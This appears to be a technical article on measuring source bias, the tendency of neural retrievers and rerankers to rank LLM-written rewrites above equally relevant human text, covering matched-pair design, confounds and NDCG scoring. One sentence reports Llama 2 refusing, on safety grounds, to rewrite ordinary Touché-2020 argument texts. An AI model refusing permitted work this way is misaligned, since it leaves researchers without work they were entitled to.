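# Testing whether neural retrievers and rerankers favor AI-generated documents over human-written ones

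## What the test asks, and the parts of a search system it concerns

Source bias is a ranking model's tendency to place text from one origin, human or language model, above equally relevant text from the other. It became a practical concern once search indexes held a lot of machine-written text alongside human-written text. Sunhao Dai and colleagues raised the question in October 2023, in a paper later presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2024. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, credit that paper with the term. Later tests mostly keep its design, in which a language model rewrites a human-written document, both versions go into one index, and researchers check which one a search system ranks higher.

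Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocktail*, a benchmark of 16 such datasets, print a pair that shows what this looks like. The query asks how many episodes are in season 4 of the television drama *Chicago Fire*. The human-written passage gives the date NBC ordered the season, the dates it began and ended, and the number of episodes, 23. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, then rewrote the passage. "Ordered" became "greenlit", "contained" became "consisted of", the footnote marks disappeared, and the dates and the 23 stayed. (The rewrite also has the series "created by" its executive producer, which the original does not state. That is a small drift in fact, with no bearing on the query.)

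If a retriever returns the rewrite first and the original second, someone looking for the episode count gets the same answer either way. But something in the wording moved the rewrite up, and the test checks whether rewrites rank first across many pairs more often than expected by chance. A single pair can't show this, because one of the two passages has to come first, and a retriever with no source bias would rank the rewrite first about half the time.

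### From the index to the citations

In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI system answers questions using documents it looks up. The index stores the documents. A first-stage retriever picks a few hundred candidates from the index, and a reranker puts them in a better order. The answering model reads the top few, writes the answer and selects which ones to cite. Some systems skip the reranker. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a medical setup in which the retrieval module can pass its top documents straight to the answering model. The source mix, meaning the shares of human-written and machine-written documents, can change at every stage after the index. A user normally sees only the mix among the citations.

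First-stage retrievers come in two main kinds. Lexical retrievers match words, and the usual one is BM25, a formula that grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in document $d$, $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\text{avgdl}$ is the average document length in the index, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants that the operator sets. The fraction levels off as $f$ grows, so the tenth mention of a word adds less than the second, and longer documents score lower for the same word counts. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) describes this formula as weighted term overlap with saturation and length normalization.

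BM25 scores the two *Chicago Fire* passages almost equally. Both contain "Chicago", "Fire" and "episodes" once and "season" twice, and they are 50 and 51 words long without the footnote marks. Neither matches the "4" in the query, since both use "fourth".

Dense retrievers compare meanings, or try to. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each text into an embedding: a long list of numbers that works as a point in space. *RocketQA* (2020) sets out the standard arrangement. One encoder embeds every passage in advance, a second embeds the query at search time, and the system returns the passages whose embeddings lie closest to the query's. The score is a dot product:

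$$s(q,d)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(d)$$

A dense retriever can connect "4" with "fourth". But every word of a passage feeds into its embedding, so replacing "ordered" with "greenlit" moves the embedding too, although the query asks about neither. Write $d^{H}$ for the human-written passage and $d^{G}$ for the generated one. The score gap between them is then

$$s(q,d^{G})-s(q,d^{H})=E_Q(q)^{\top}\big(E_P(d^{G})-E_P(d^{H})\big).$$

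If rewriting tends to shift passage embeddings in a direction that query embeddings also share, rewritten passages will score higher for queries on any topic. In BM25, by contrast, words outside the query can affect a passage's score only through document length.

Many systems use both kinds of retriever. *NoveltyScope* (2026), a research assistant that checks how new a scientific paper's ideas are, sends each query to BM25 and to a dense retriever, then merges the two ranked lists. It scores a document in each list by dividing a weight by the sum of a constant and the document's rank, then adds the scores. Any source bias in the dense list is therefore weaker in the merged list, and a tester who sees only the merged list cannot tell which retriever the bias came from.

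A reranker takes the query and a candidate document as one input, so each word of the query can interact with each word of the document. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) describes this design, the cross-encoder, as the dominant one. It is usually more accurate but always requires more computation, because the system cannot compute anything ahead of time and must run the model on every query-document pair. This is practical for a few hundred candidates but not for a whole index. General-purpose language models can also rerank, either by scoring candidates one at a time (pointwise), comparing two at a time (pairwise), or writing out the whole order at once (listwise). The multi-stage arrangement is now common, and the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) lists Facebook Search and Walmart's product search among its users.

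A reranker can reorder the documents that the first-stage retriever returns, but it cannot bring back a document that the retriever left out. In *Cocktail*, for example, the rerankers normally receive the top 100 documents from BM25. A human-written passage that BM25 ranks 101st never reaches the reranker, however highly the reranker would have scored it.

### Relevance fine-tuning

Dense retrievers and cross-encoders mostly begin as general language models such as BERT, which are trained to predict missing words and not for search. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes adapting such a model by training it further on labeled data from the target task. For search, these are relevance labels, which are judgments of whether a given passage answers a given query.

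The training data usually comes from MS MARCO. *MS MARCO* (2016) describes 1,010,916 anonymized questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing and 8,841,823 passages from about 3.6 million web documents. Its makers built it for reading comprehension, with ranking as one of three proposed tasks, but it became widely used for ranking. Xion and Nejdl call fine-tuning on it the de facto standard for retrievers that aim at top results.

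Each training example needs a query, a passage that answers it (the positive) and some passages that do not (the negatives). People label the positives but generally not the negatives, so the training program samples those. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) tried three kinds of negatives: random passages, passages that BM25 ranks highly although they lack the answer, and positives for other questions. Its best model used the positives for the other questions in the same training batch plus one BM25 negative. Reusing positives from the batch adds almost no work, since a batch of $B$ questions already contains $B-1$ negatives for each question.

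Training then minimizes a contrastive loss. The one in *GNN-encoder* (2022) simplifies to

$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{p^{-}}\exp\big[s(q,p^{-})-s(q,p^{+})\big]\Big)$$

with $p^{+}$ for the positive and $p^{-}$ for each negative. With a single negative whose score equals the positive's, the loss is about 0.69. If the positive pulls two points ahead, the loss drops to about 0.13. Step by step, training adjusts the encoders so that positives pull ahead.

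The formula does not specify why a positive should score higher than a negative. A retriever can lower the loss by using any regularity that separates positives from negatives in the training data, even one that has nothing to do with the query, such as smoother prose. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* that retrievers pick up a source bias in this way. This can happen even with MS MARCO, which dates from 2016 and whose web passages predate ChatGPT by years, because the retriever does not need to see machine-written text in training. It is enough that the passages people labeled relevant differ from the rest in some of the same ways that machine-written text differs from human text.

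Some retrievers are also available in a version from before this step. Contriever's developers, for instance, first trained it on raw text without relevance labels, then fine-tuned it on MS MARCO. Testers can run both versions on the same matched pairs to see how training on the labels changed the results.

### The counterfactual behind the definition

A test for source bias checks whether a document's rank would change if only its authorship changed. The most direct method is to replace one human-written passage in an index with a language model's rewrite, leave everything else unchanged, and run the same query again. If ranks move in a consistent direction over many queries, the ranking model has a source bias, which may favor either AI-generated or human-written text.

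In practice, testers put both versions of each document into a mixed corpus and check which ranks higher. For a dense retriever or a pointwise reranker, this favors the same version as testing with only one version in the corpus at a time, because each document's score depends only on the query and that document. This is nearly true of BM25, although adding documents slightly changes its word weights and average document length. A listwise reranker reads the candidates together, so a near-duplicate could affect where it ranks either version. For such a model, a mixed-corpus result is weaker evidence of how each version would rank without the other.

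The ranking models in these tests do not see a byline, so changing "only the authorship" between the two runs means changing the wording that comes with a different author. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, draw this as a causal graph. The meanings of the query and the document together determine true relevance, which ought to determine the score. Authorship affects the score along a separate path, through the document's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Whether perplexity correctly describes that path is disputed, but the graph still gives a useful definition of source bias as any effect of authorship on the score that does not go through true relevance.

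Source bias can be close to zero, so it needs to be measured separately for each model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a language model rewrite documents with the same kind of plain instruction and found that the scores of one reranker, RankT5, barely changed for the vast majority of query-document pairs.

### Other reasons an answer may cite machine-written pages

Even if an AI system has no source bias, eight of the ten documents it cites in an answer could be machine-written.

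Search results may contain mostly AI-generated text simply because the index does. If language models wrote 80 of every 100 relevant documents on a topic, a ranking model with no source bias will tend to return eight AI-generated documents in every ten results. A mixed corpus rules out this explanation by pairing each human-written document with one AI-generated rewrite.

Machine-written pages may also rank higher because they answer the question better. A page generated to address one exact question can be more relevant than a forum thread where the answer appears in the ninth reply, and a search system should rank the more relevant page higher. To keep this effect out of the test, Dai and colleagues gave Llama 2 only the human-written document, not the query, so that the model could not tailor the rewrite to it.

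Writing quality is harder to set aside than relevance, because a retriever should arguably rank the clearer of two equally relevant passages higher. Under the definition used here, this preference is still source bias if the clarity comes with machine authorship, since both passages answer the query equally well. Whether it is also a fault depends on what the operator wants from the ranking. An operator who wants to credit original authors will mind it more than one who only wants readers to get the answer quickly.

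Finally, the retriever may have delivered an even mix, and the answering model may have cited mostly the machine-written documents. This seems plausible because Wang and colleagues point to several studies in which language models, used as judges, overrated machine-written text. But models that overrate such text as judges may not favor it when answering questions, and *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) argues that they do not. To tell whether the answering model introduced the imbalance, one needs the list of documents it received as well as its citations.

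Each cause needs a different fix, so replacing the retriever does little good if the problem is in the index. An operator can filter an index that is full of generated pages, retrain or replace a biased retriever, or change the instructions or the model if the problem is in how the system answers.

The matched pair probably understates the problem for someone reading the answer. The two *Chicago Fire* passages give the same count, so their order hardly matters. On the open web, machine-written text is often not a faithful copy of anything, and a ranking model that favors it in a tie will presumably also favor it when it is a little less relevant, or wrong. Huang and colleagues worry that fluent but less reliable passages will surface first. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a collection of 120 health documents, with ten planted among them that are labeled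 as AI-generated or user-generated. These ten stay close to the test queries in meaning but make false or misleading medical claims. The paper's baseline retriever ranks by similarity alone, so nothing in its score favors a peer-reviewed clinical study over an AI-generated health post. If the retriever also has a source bias toward machine-written text, the clinical study starts at a disadvantage, and a reader who checks only the citations may never learn that it was in the index.

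## Writing matched pairs of documents that differ only in authorship

To attribute a difference in rank to authorship, a tester needs two documents that answer the query equally well. Most source-bias tests get them with a method from *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the paper that started this line of work. An LLM rewrites a human-written document, and the rewrite keeps the original's relevance label, so testers don't need new labels. But rewriting always changes other things about the document besides its authorship.

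### The recipe

1. Take a search collection whose documents and relevance labels predate language models. Nobody can reliably pick out the machine-written text in a newer collection, so age is the best evidence that people wrote the human half.
2. Have a language model rewrite every document, relevant or not, without seeing any query. The original prompt was "Please rewrite the following text", followed by the document.
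3. Strip the chat boilerplate from the replies, such as "Sure, here's a possible rewrite of the text:".
4. Copy the relevance labels. If a person judged the original relevant to a query, the rewrite gets the same label for that query.
5. Put both versions of every document into one index, the mixed corpus.

Hiding the query prevents tailored rewrites, and Dai and colleagues give two other reasons for doing so in *Cocktail*. The query may have been in the model's training data, and length is easier to control when the model has a text to rewrite. The irrelevant documents need rewriting too. If only the relevant ones had machine versions, every machine-written text in the index would be relevant to some query, and a retriever that favored machine text would look more accurate than it is.

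Llama 2 refused to rewrite some documents on safety grounds, especially in Touché-2020, a collection of arguments about contentious questions. *Cocktail* uses the human text in place of each missing rewrite, so these pairs are two copies of the same document. A dense retriever gives both copies the same score, and their order depends on how the software breaks ties. A tester should drop these pairs before scoring.

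An invented pair will help with the checks below. Suppose the query is "how long is the ferry to Sorn" and a local website has this passage:

> The ferry from Port Aldwick to Sorn takes 55 minutes. It runs four times a day in summer and twice in winter, and it won't sail if the wind is above force 8. Bring cash, the kiosk has no card reader.

A model that sees only this passage might return:

> The ferry runs from Port Aldwick to the island of Sorn four times daily in summer and twice daily in winter. The crossing takes about 55 minutes. Ferries do not run in high winds. Passengers should carry cash.

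Both passages go into the index with the label "relevant".

### The collections that testers use

Dai and colleagues first applied this method to two collections. SciFact+AIGC (AIGC stands for AI-generated content) has 300 scientific claims as queries and 5,183 research abstracts as documents. NQ320K+AIGC has 7,830 questions that people typed into Google and 109,739 passages from Wikipedia. Each query has about one relevant document, or two once the rewrites are in the index. Llama 2 rewrote both collections. ChatGPT rewrote only SciFact, because rewriting the larger collection with it would have cost too much.

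*Cocktail* extended this to 16 datasets. Fifteen come from existing benchmarks and cover medicine, finance, science, Wikipedia and general web search, with tasks ranging from question answering to finding duplicate forum posts. The smallest Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, rewrote all the documents. Its prompt put the document before the instruction, which helps a model follow the instruction when the text is long. To save computation, Dai and colleagues shrank the largest collections. They kept every document that appears in the labels and added random others where too few remained. They also dropped texts under 10 or over 2,000 words.

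The sixteenth dataset, NQ-UTD, is new and has 800 documents and 80 questions about events between November 2023 and January 2024, such as who won the 2023 FIFA Club World Cup. Five people labeled each document irrelevant, partly relevant or relevant, and the majority vote set the final label. GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training data stopped in April 2023, answered none of the questions correctly, so a model of that period could not have added the answers from its training data when rewriting the documents.

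But NQ-UTD lacks the guarantee in step 1. Its documents came from Google results, X, Reddit, Wikipedia, Quora and Facebook about a year after ChatGPT appeared, so some of the "human-written" ones may be machine-written. Such mislabeling would make the two halves more alike and shrink any measured bias.

To make *Cocktail* harder, Dai and colleagues generated several rewrites of each document in four collections (MS MARCO, HotpotQA, DBPedia and NQ-UTD), then used the language model BERT to filter and merge them. DL19 and DL20 also use the MS MARCO passages, so this affects six of the 16 datasets. Most retrievers tested on *Cocktail* are built on BERT or a close relative, so if the filter kept the versions that BERT matched most easily, these six datasets would exaggerate the bias. The other ten have a single rewrite per document, and reporting their results separately would avoid this problem.

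### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

Copying the labels is safe only if the rewrites keep the meaning, and Dai and colleagues checked this in several ways.

They began with shared vocabulary. For the sets of words in the human text $d^H$ and the generated text $d^G$, they computed

$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{|d^G\cap d^H|}{|d^G\cup d^H|},\qquad \text{Overlap}=\frac{|d^G\cap d^H|}{|d^H|}.$$

Typical values were about 0.6 and 0.8 on SciFact, and about 0.4 and 0.6 on NQ320K. The original ferry passage has 36 distinct words and the rewrite has 35. They share 19, which gives 0.37 and 0.53, slightly below the typical NQ320K values. These values measure only how much the wording changed, so replacing "55" with "35" would barely move them even though it changes the meaning.

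To compare meaning, Dai and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002. The cosine similarity between a document and its rewrite was mostly above 0.95 (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). *Cocktail* adds a baseline by pairing human documents at random with rewrites of other documents. These random pairs average 0.71 across its datasets, while matched pairs average 0.98.

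Even unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of 0.71 under this model, so 0.98 for a matched pair is less impressive than it sounds. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of $c$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, which is about 0.19 for a matched pair and 0.76 for a random one. A rewrite is thus about a quarter as far from its original as an unrelated document is. That is close enough to show that both texts are about the same thing, but the rewrite could still be missing a fact, or cause the small shifts in score that decide which of two near-identical passages ranks first.

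Using an embedding model to check that the pairs match in meaning is also circular, because it assumes some of what the test is meant to find out. Dense retrievers are themselves embedding models, and such models may respond to things other than meaning. The ferry pair would very likely pass the check even if one version gave the wrong crossing time.

Next, Dai and colleagues ran retrievers on each version of the corpus separately. They measured NDCG@1, which for these two collections is the percentage of queries whose top result is relevant. On SciFact, the dense retriever Contriever scored 54.0 on the human corpus and 55.7 on the rewritten one, while BM25 scored 46.0 and 46.3. On NQ320K, all six retrievers did slightly worse on the rewrites. Contriever fell from 58.2 to 57.1, and TF-IDF, an older word-matching method, fell from 12.2 to 9.4.

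This is better evidence than the similarity scores. When every document in the index is a rewrite, a general preference for machine style helps relevant and irrelevant documents alike and cancels out. Retrieval accuracy then depends on whether the rewrites kept what distinguishes each document from the others, and they mostly did. The exceptions in *Cocktail* are mainly in small datasets. The retriever TAS-B drops from 75.0 to 63.0 on TREC-COVID and from 55.1 to 38.8 on Touché-2020, but these have about 50 queries each, so some of the drop is noise.

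A rewrite could lose the answer and still pass this check, because a retriever can find the right document by its topic. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight retrieval models on 250 pairs of documents. In each pair, one document contained the answer among unrelated sentences, and the other was short and only repeated the name in the query. No model scored the document with the answer higher in more than 8% of the pairs. This is a worst case, because the pairs were built to be as misleading as possible, but it does mean that a good retrieval score is poor evidence that a particular fact survived the rewrite.

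Dai and colleagues drew 50 triples at random from each of SciFact and NQ320K, each with a query, a human document and its rewrite. At least three people judged whether one text was more relevant, without knowing which was the rewrite. The majority called the two equally relevant in 100% of the SciFact triples and 98% of the NQ320K ones, though at least one rater saw a difference in about 18% of those cases. The majority also called the writing quality equal in 86% of the SciFact pairs and 90% of the NQ320K ones, but the vote was unanimous in only 47% and 60% of those.

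I would not put much weight on the 100%. The raters were the authors and their colleagues. They may often have been able to guess which text a machine had written, and the study depended on the pairs being equal. Even with 50 out of 50 pairs rated equal, the true rate of unequal pairs could plausibly be nearly 6%. *Cocktail* repeated the check with graduate students and colleagues on 20 triples per dataset. It found 95.9% equal on average, but only 85% for SciFact, which had scored 100% before.

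The raters also compared relevance to only one query. That is enough to justify copying that query's label, but a rewrite can pass this check while changing facts that the query does not touch. Both ferry passages are equally relevant to "how long is the ferry to Sorn", but only the original directly answers "can I pay by card at the Sorn ferry kiosk". If the collection contained the second query, its copied label would be wrong.

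Later studies mostly rely on these checks. For instance, Xion and Nejdl reuse both original collections and rely on Dai and colleagues for the claim that the paired documents have the same meaning. Papers that find the same bias on the same pairs confirm each other's measurements of the retrievers, but any flaw in the pairs affects all of the papers.

### What else changes in a rewrite

*Cocktail* prints a sample pair for each dataset, and the samples reveal more about drift than the averages do. In a passage on tax deductions, a "rather corny acronym", CORN, became a "straightforward acronym", CLEAR. A film company founded by an actor became a "renowned" one founded by a "talented" actor, the son of a "legendary" one. A forum user asked whether to write "the rest of the staff is" or "are", giving both forms with a slash. Llama 2's rewrite kept only "are", which removed the choice the user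 was asking about. In another sample, "Cluster analysis or clustering" was cut to "Clustering", which loses one of the two names a person might search for.

These are single examples, so they can't establish how often this happens, but they show that lost and added facts are a normal result of a plain rewriting prompt.

The ferry rewrite has the same kinds of drift. The original makes seven claims: the route, the crossing time, the summer timetable, the winter timetable, the wind limit, the advice to bring cash and the lack of a card reader. The rewrite keeps four of these intact. It adds "approximately" to the crossing time, omits the number from the wind limit, and leaves out the card reader. It also says that Sorn is an island, which the original does not.

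**Length.** The machine rewrites are shorter than the human texts in 15 of the 16 *Cocktail* datasets. In TREC-COVID, the human texts average 197.6 words and the rewrites 165.9. In FiQA-2018, the finance collection, the human texts average 133.2 words and the rewrites 107.8. Dai and colleagues describe the difference as minimal. That is fair for some datasets, such as HotpotQA (67.9 against 66.6 words), but hard to defend for TREC-COVID and FiQA-2018. The ferry passage went from 41 words to 39.

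Dense retrievers tend to score short texts higher. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia passages in which people had marked which sentence states which fact. They turned a fact into a query and compared the score of the marked sentence alone with the score of that sentence followed by the rest of its article. Both texts contain the answer, but the retrievers scored the single sentence significantly higher. This is probably because a dense retriever represents the whole text as one embedding, so unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one. *Masking or Mitigating?*, a study of six retrievers by Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, also reports a bias toward brevity, along with biases toward early answers, exact word matches and repetition.

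The difference in length between one sentence and a whole article is much larger than the difference between 166 and 198 words, so these results establish the direction in which shorter rewrites would shift a test's results, but not by how much.

**Position of the answer.** In the same study, Fayyaz and colleagues moved the marked answer sentence from the start of the text to later positions and changed nothing else. Every retriever scored the text lower when the answer came later. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) shuffled the sentences at random and found that whichever came first still had the most weight in the embedding, which rules out the explanation that the first sentence has more weight only because writers put the important sentence first.

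A rewrite that reorders a passage can therefore score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to style. In the ferry example, "55" is the ninth word of the original but the 27th of the rewrite, after the timetable, which puts the machine version at a disadvantage. If a retriever still ranked the rewrite first, something else would have had to outweigh that disadvantage.

**Style.** The ferry rewrite is more formal than the original, replacing "bring cash" with "passengers should carry cash". How much this matters depends on the rewriting prompt. *Writing Style Matters* (2024) provides the best evidence. It had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions in nine styles. One used the plain prompt of Dai and colleagues, and others asked for concise professional prose, simple language, slang with emojis, or emotive prose full of metaphors. Ten retrieval models, nine of them embedding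 models, then ranked the original and its nine rewrites for each query.

Only one embedding model, the older baseline all-mpnet-base-v2, ranked the plain rewrite above the human original on average. The newer general-purpose models ranked the original higher, and most put the informal and emotive versions near the bottom. Two of them, SFR-Embedding-2_R and multilingual-e5-large-instruct, ranked the "clear and simple" rewrite first and the human original second. For these two models, one line in the prompt determines whether GPT-4o text ranks above or below human text.

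The style of the queries also affects the rankings. When GPT-4o rewrote the queries as slang with emojis, most of the models moved the slang documents to the top. People wrote the queries in the standard collections, which may slightly help the human-written documents.

This study has two possible confounds. Four of the nine styles also produced longer texts, so style and length change together in those cases. The human originals are Wikipedia passages from a widely used public dataset, and a newer embedding model may have been trained on them but not on the rewrites. It could then favor the originals regardless of who wrote them. The same problem applies to any test that runs recent models on old public collections.

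Rewrites also differ from their originals in perplexity, though the pairs alone can't show whether that drives the rankings.

### Reversing the length difference

Length is the easiest of these confounders to manipulate, and Huang and colleagues did so in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They reasoned that if retrievers favor the machine-written versions because they are shorter, the preference should vanish or reverse when those versions are longer.

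They had a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrite the human documents in 14 of the *Cocktail* datasets. The prompt told it to keep the meaning and make the text slightly longer, for example by 10%. The model often overshot, and the new versions were between 3% (Touché-2020) and 45% (DBPedia) longer than the human text. MS MARCO passages average 59 words in the original, 56 in *Cocktail*'s rewrite and 82 in the lengthened one.

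They then ran 13 retrievers on the new pairs and scored them by ΔNDSR@5, the rank-weighted human share of the top five results minus the machine share. Zero means an even split, and negative values mean more machine text. The main comparison concerns five dense retrievers that had relevance fine-tuning. With *Cocktail*'s shorter rewrites, all 70 combinations of these retrievers and the 14 datasets lean toward machine text. With the lengthened rewrites, 64 of the 70 still do. Averaging the published figures over the datasets gives:

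| Retriever | Mean ΔNDSR@5, shorter rewrites | Mean ΔNDSR@5, longer rewrites | Datasets leaning to machine text, longer rewrites | Of these, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 | −0.069 | 12 of 14 | 8 |
| TAS-B | −0.115 | −0.043 | 13 of 14 | 7 |
| coCondenser | −0.104 | −0.035 | 12 of 14 | 8 |
| RetroMAE | −0.099 | −0.050 | 13 of 14 | 6 |
| DRAGON | −0.099 | −0.039 | 14 of 14 | 5 |

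The preference for machine text shrinks by more than half across the five, from about −0.105 to −0.047, but keeps its direction. Of the 64 results that still favor machine text, only 34 are statistically significant. Six results switch to favoring human text, five of them significantly. Four of the six are on HotpotQA, where the rewrites grew by 36% but the original preference was already tiny (between −0.014 and −0.020).

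The other eight retrievers were five general-purpose embedding models and three models with no relevance fine-tuning. Their preferences were mixed at first, and they leaned toward the human versions in 67 of 112 combinations. With longer machine text, that rose to 78.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the last three models on MS MARCO and tested them on the same lengthened pairs. The fine-tuned models favored the machine text in 34 of 42 cases. The clearest example is SimCSE, which favored the human version on all 14 datasets before fine-tuning and the machine version on 12 of them afterward. The passages were identical in both runs, so length can't explain the change.

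I think this experiment rules out brevity as the whole explanation, but it is much less clear how much of the original effect brevity accounts for. The two sets of rewrites differ in length, but they also come from different models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, so a difference between generators could explain part of the drop of more than half. Huang and colleagues tested another generator, Qwen3-32B, on five datasets with the same five retrievers, and all 25 combinations favored its text. Qwen models in general are therefore unlikely to write text that retrievers disfavor, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of length. Isolating it would require one model to write a shorter, an equally long and a longer version of each document.

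Asking a model for more words with the same information is also odd, because it can comply by padding, which dilutes the answer, or by adding facts, which changes the content. For the ferry passage, the 10% target would be about 45 words. "Passengers should carry cash, as the kiosk has no card reader" would restore a lost fact, while "Travelers are advised to plan their journey in advance" would be padding.

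### Controls for a careful test

The most important missing control is a human paraphrase. In the standard design, the human text is always an original and the machine text is always a rewrite, so either authorship or rewriting could explain a difference in ranking. Anyone who rewrites a passage may drop asides and smooth the grammar. If retrievers rank text higher after these edits, they would appear to favor machine-written text even if authorship had no effect.

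The remedy is to have people paraphrase some of the originals under the same instruction, without seeing the query. For the ferry passage, a person might write:

> The crossing from Port Aldwick to Sorn takes 55 minutes. Four boats run each day in summer and two in winter, but none run when the wind is above force 8. You'll need cash because the kiosk doesn't take cards.

This has 39 words, the same as the machine version. Call it $d^{P}$. For a retriever that scores documents one at a time, the original gap then splits into two parts:

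$$s(q,d^{G})-s(q,d^{H})=\underbrace{s(q,d^{G})-s(q,d^{P})}_{\text{machine against human rewriter}}+\underbrace{s(q,d^{P})-s(q,d^{H})}_{\text{rewriting itself}}$$

If the first part accounts for most of the gap across many documents, the retriever is responding to something specific to machine-written text. If the second part does, the retriever favors rewritten text, regardless of who rewrote it.

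No published source-bias test appears to include such an arm. The closest earlier work is *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), a framework for probing ranking models with pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property. *ABNIRML* excludes plain paraphrases, because each text is a paraphrase of the other and nothing determines which belongs in which group. A source-bias test avoids this problem because it records which text came first and who wrote the second. To study fluency, *ABNIRML* proposes using human-written pairs from the JFLEG dataset, because it is hard to make a program raise or lower fluency reliably. It reports that neural rankers can behave unexpectedly when a document's fluency or formality changes. This supports the suspicion that human editing alone could change a document's rank, but it does not measure by how much.

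Nobody has done this, probably because of the cost, but the tester needs human paraphrases for only some of the relevant documents. If a retriever truly preferred one version in 60% of pairs, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. The harder part is making sure that the paraphrasers don't use a language model themselves.

The machine-written documents need more variety as well. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and newer models have long since replaced it, so a result for its 7-billion-parameter version covers only one outdated model. A test should use several current generators and more than one prompt, and report the results for each separately. Averaging them could hide the sort of reversal that *Writing Style Matters* found between a plain and a simple rewrite.

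The tester should also check the facts separately, without using embeddings. To do this, the tester splits the original into single claims, such as the seven in the ferry passage, and marks each as kept, changed or lost in the rewrite. Splitting the rewrite into claims and checking them against the original catches additions. A language model can do the first pass, and people who had no part in the study should check a sample. The tester must drop pairs in which the answer to the query changed, because their label is now wrong. Pairs in which only other facts changed can stay, but the tester should report the result with and without them. For example, the ferry pair can be used for the question about crossing time, with a note that "55" became "approximately 55", but not for the question about paying by card.

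The simplest way to match length and position is to generate several rewrites and keep one that is within, say, 5% of the original's length and has the answer in the same sentence. The selection should use only those two criteria, because letting a neural model choose would bring back the problem with *Cocktail*'s BERT filter. The ferry rewrite meets both criteria. It is 5% shorter than the original and keeps the crossing time in the first sentence, although 18 words later. A stricter test would also match the order of the claims.

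Models also often write web text from a title or a question, with no original to rewrite. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* compares ordinary machine-written passages with ones produced by answering a question from the source text and with longer, more detailed ones. A model that answers "how long is the ferry to Sorn" would probably open with the 55 minutes and might leave out the wind limit. Someone would have to judge that page's relevance afresh, because there is no original whose label it could inherit. Pages written from scratch are closer to what a search engine handles, but rewrites are better for isolating authorship. A test can include both if it keeps their scores separate.

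## Running the ranking test and scoring the preference

Once the mixed corpus is ready, the tester runs an ordinary retrieval experiment by indexing the corpus, sending the collection's original queries to the retriever and saving the ranked lists. Scoring the lists is harder than producing them because two common metrics can give correct but very different values for the same retriever and documents, such as −29.6 and −0.025.

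### The run

Each document needs an ID that records its pair and its source, such as 0412-H for a human-written passage and 0412-G for the rewrite. The ID must stay out of the text that the retriever reads. Both versions should have the same length limit. *Cocktail*, by Dai and colleagues, and the 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues both cut documents off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The human-written texts are usually longer, so they lose their endings more often, and it helps to count how many documents from each source hit the limit. For a dense retriever, exact search over all the embeddings is safer than the approximate search that large systems use for speed, which can skip one member of a pair by accident.

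The test uses the queries as people wrote them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had GPT-4 rephrase the queries of eight collections, which weakened or reversed lexical retrievers' preference for human-written documents. An AI system that rewrites users' questions before searching therefore needs a separate run with rewritten queries.

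The tester should save the whole ranked list with its scores, at least 100 results deep, and the scores of both documents in every relevant pair, even when neither made the list. With a dense retriever, computing these pair scores takes one dot product per document. The top five results alone are enough for some metrics, but not for the win rate or the score margin described below.

Ties need to be handled before scoring the preference, because the two versions of a document often have nearly equal scores, and low-precision arithmetic can round them to the same number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.8120 and 0.8125 both become 0.8125. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) recommends computing the final scores at higher precision and using metrics that account for ties.

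Evaluation software may then order the tied documents by a rule unrelated to their text. The standard program trec_eval re-sorts each list by score and breaks ties internally (*Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking*, 2018). *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) reports that it breaks them by document ID. If the IDs within each pair differ only in a final H or G, the same source wins every tie within a pair. A simple check is to index two identical copies of the human corpus, label one of them "machine" and run the whole pipeline, since any preference in the result comes from the software.

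### NDCG, scored once for each source

Dai and colleagues score each ranked list twice. For the human score, they treat every machine-written document as irrelevant, and for the machine score they do the reverse. The documents keep their ranks both times, so a machine-written rewrite at rank 1 still pushes its human-written original to rank 2 or lower.

The score is usually NDCG@k, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top k results. Each relevant document earns a credit that shrinks with its rank $i$ according to $1/\log_2(i+1)$. This gives 1 at rank 1, then 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. The credits in the top k add up to the "discounted cumulative gain", and dividing by the highest total possible normalizes it. *CoHyDE* (2026), a paper on finding software tools for language models, uses this version for yes/no labels:

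$$\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{rel}_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,R)}1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

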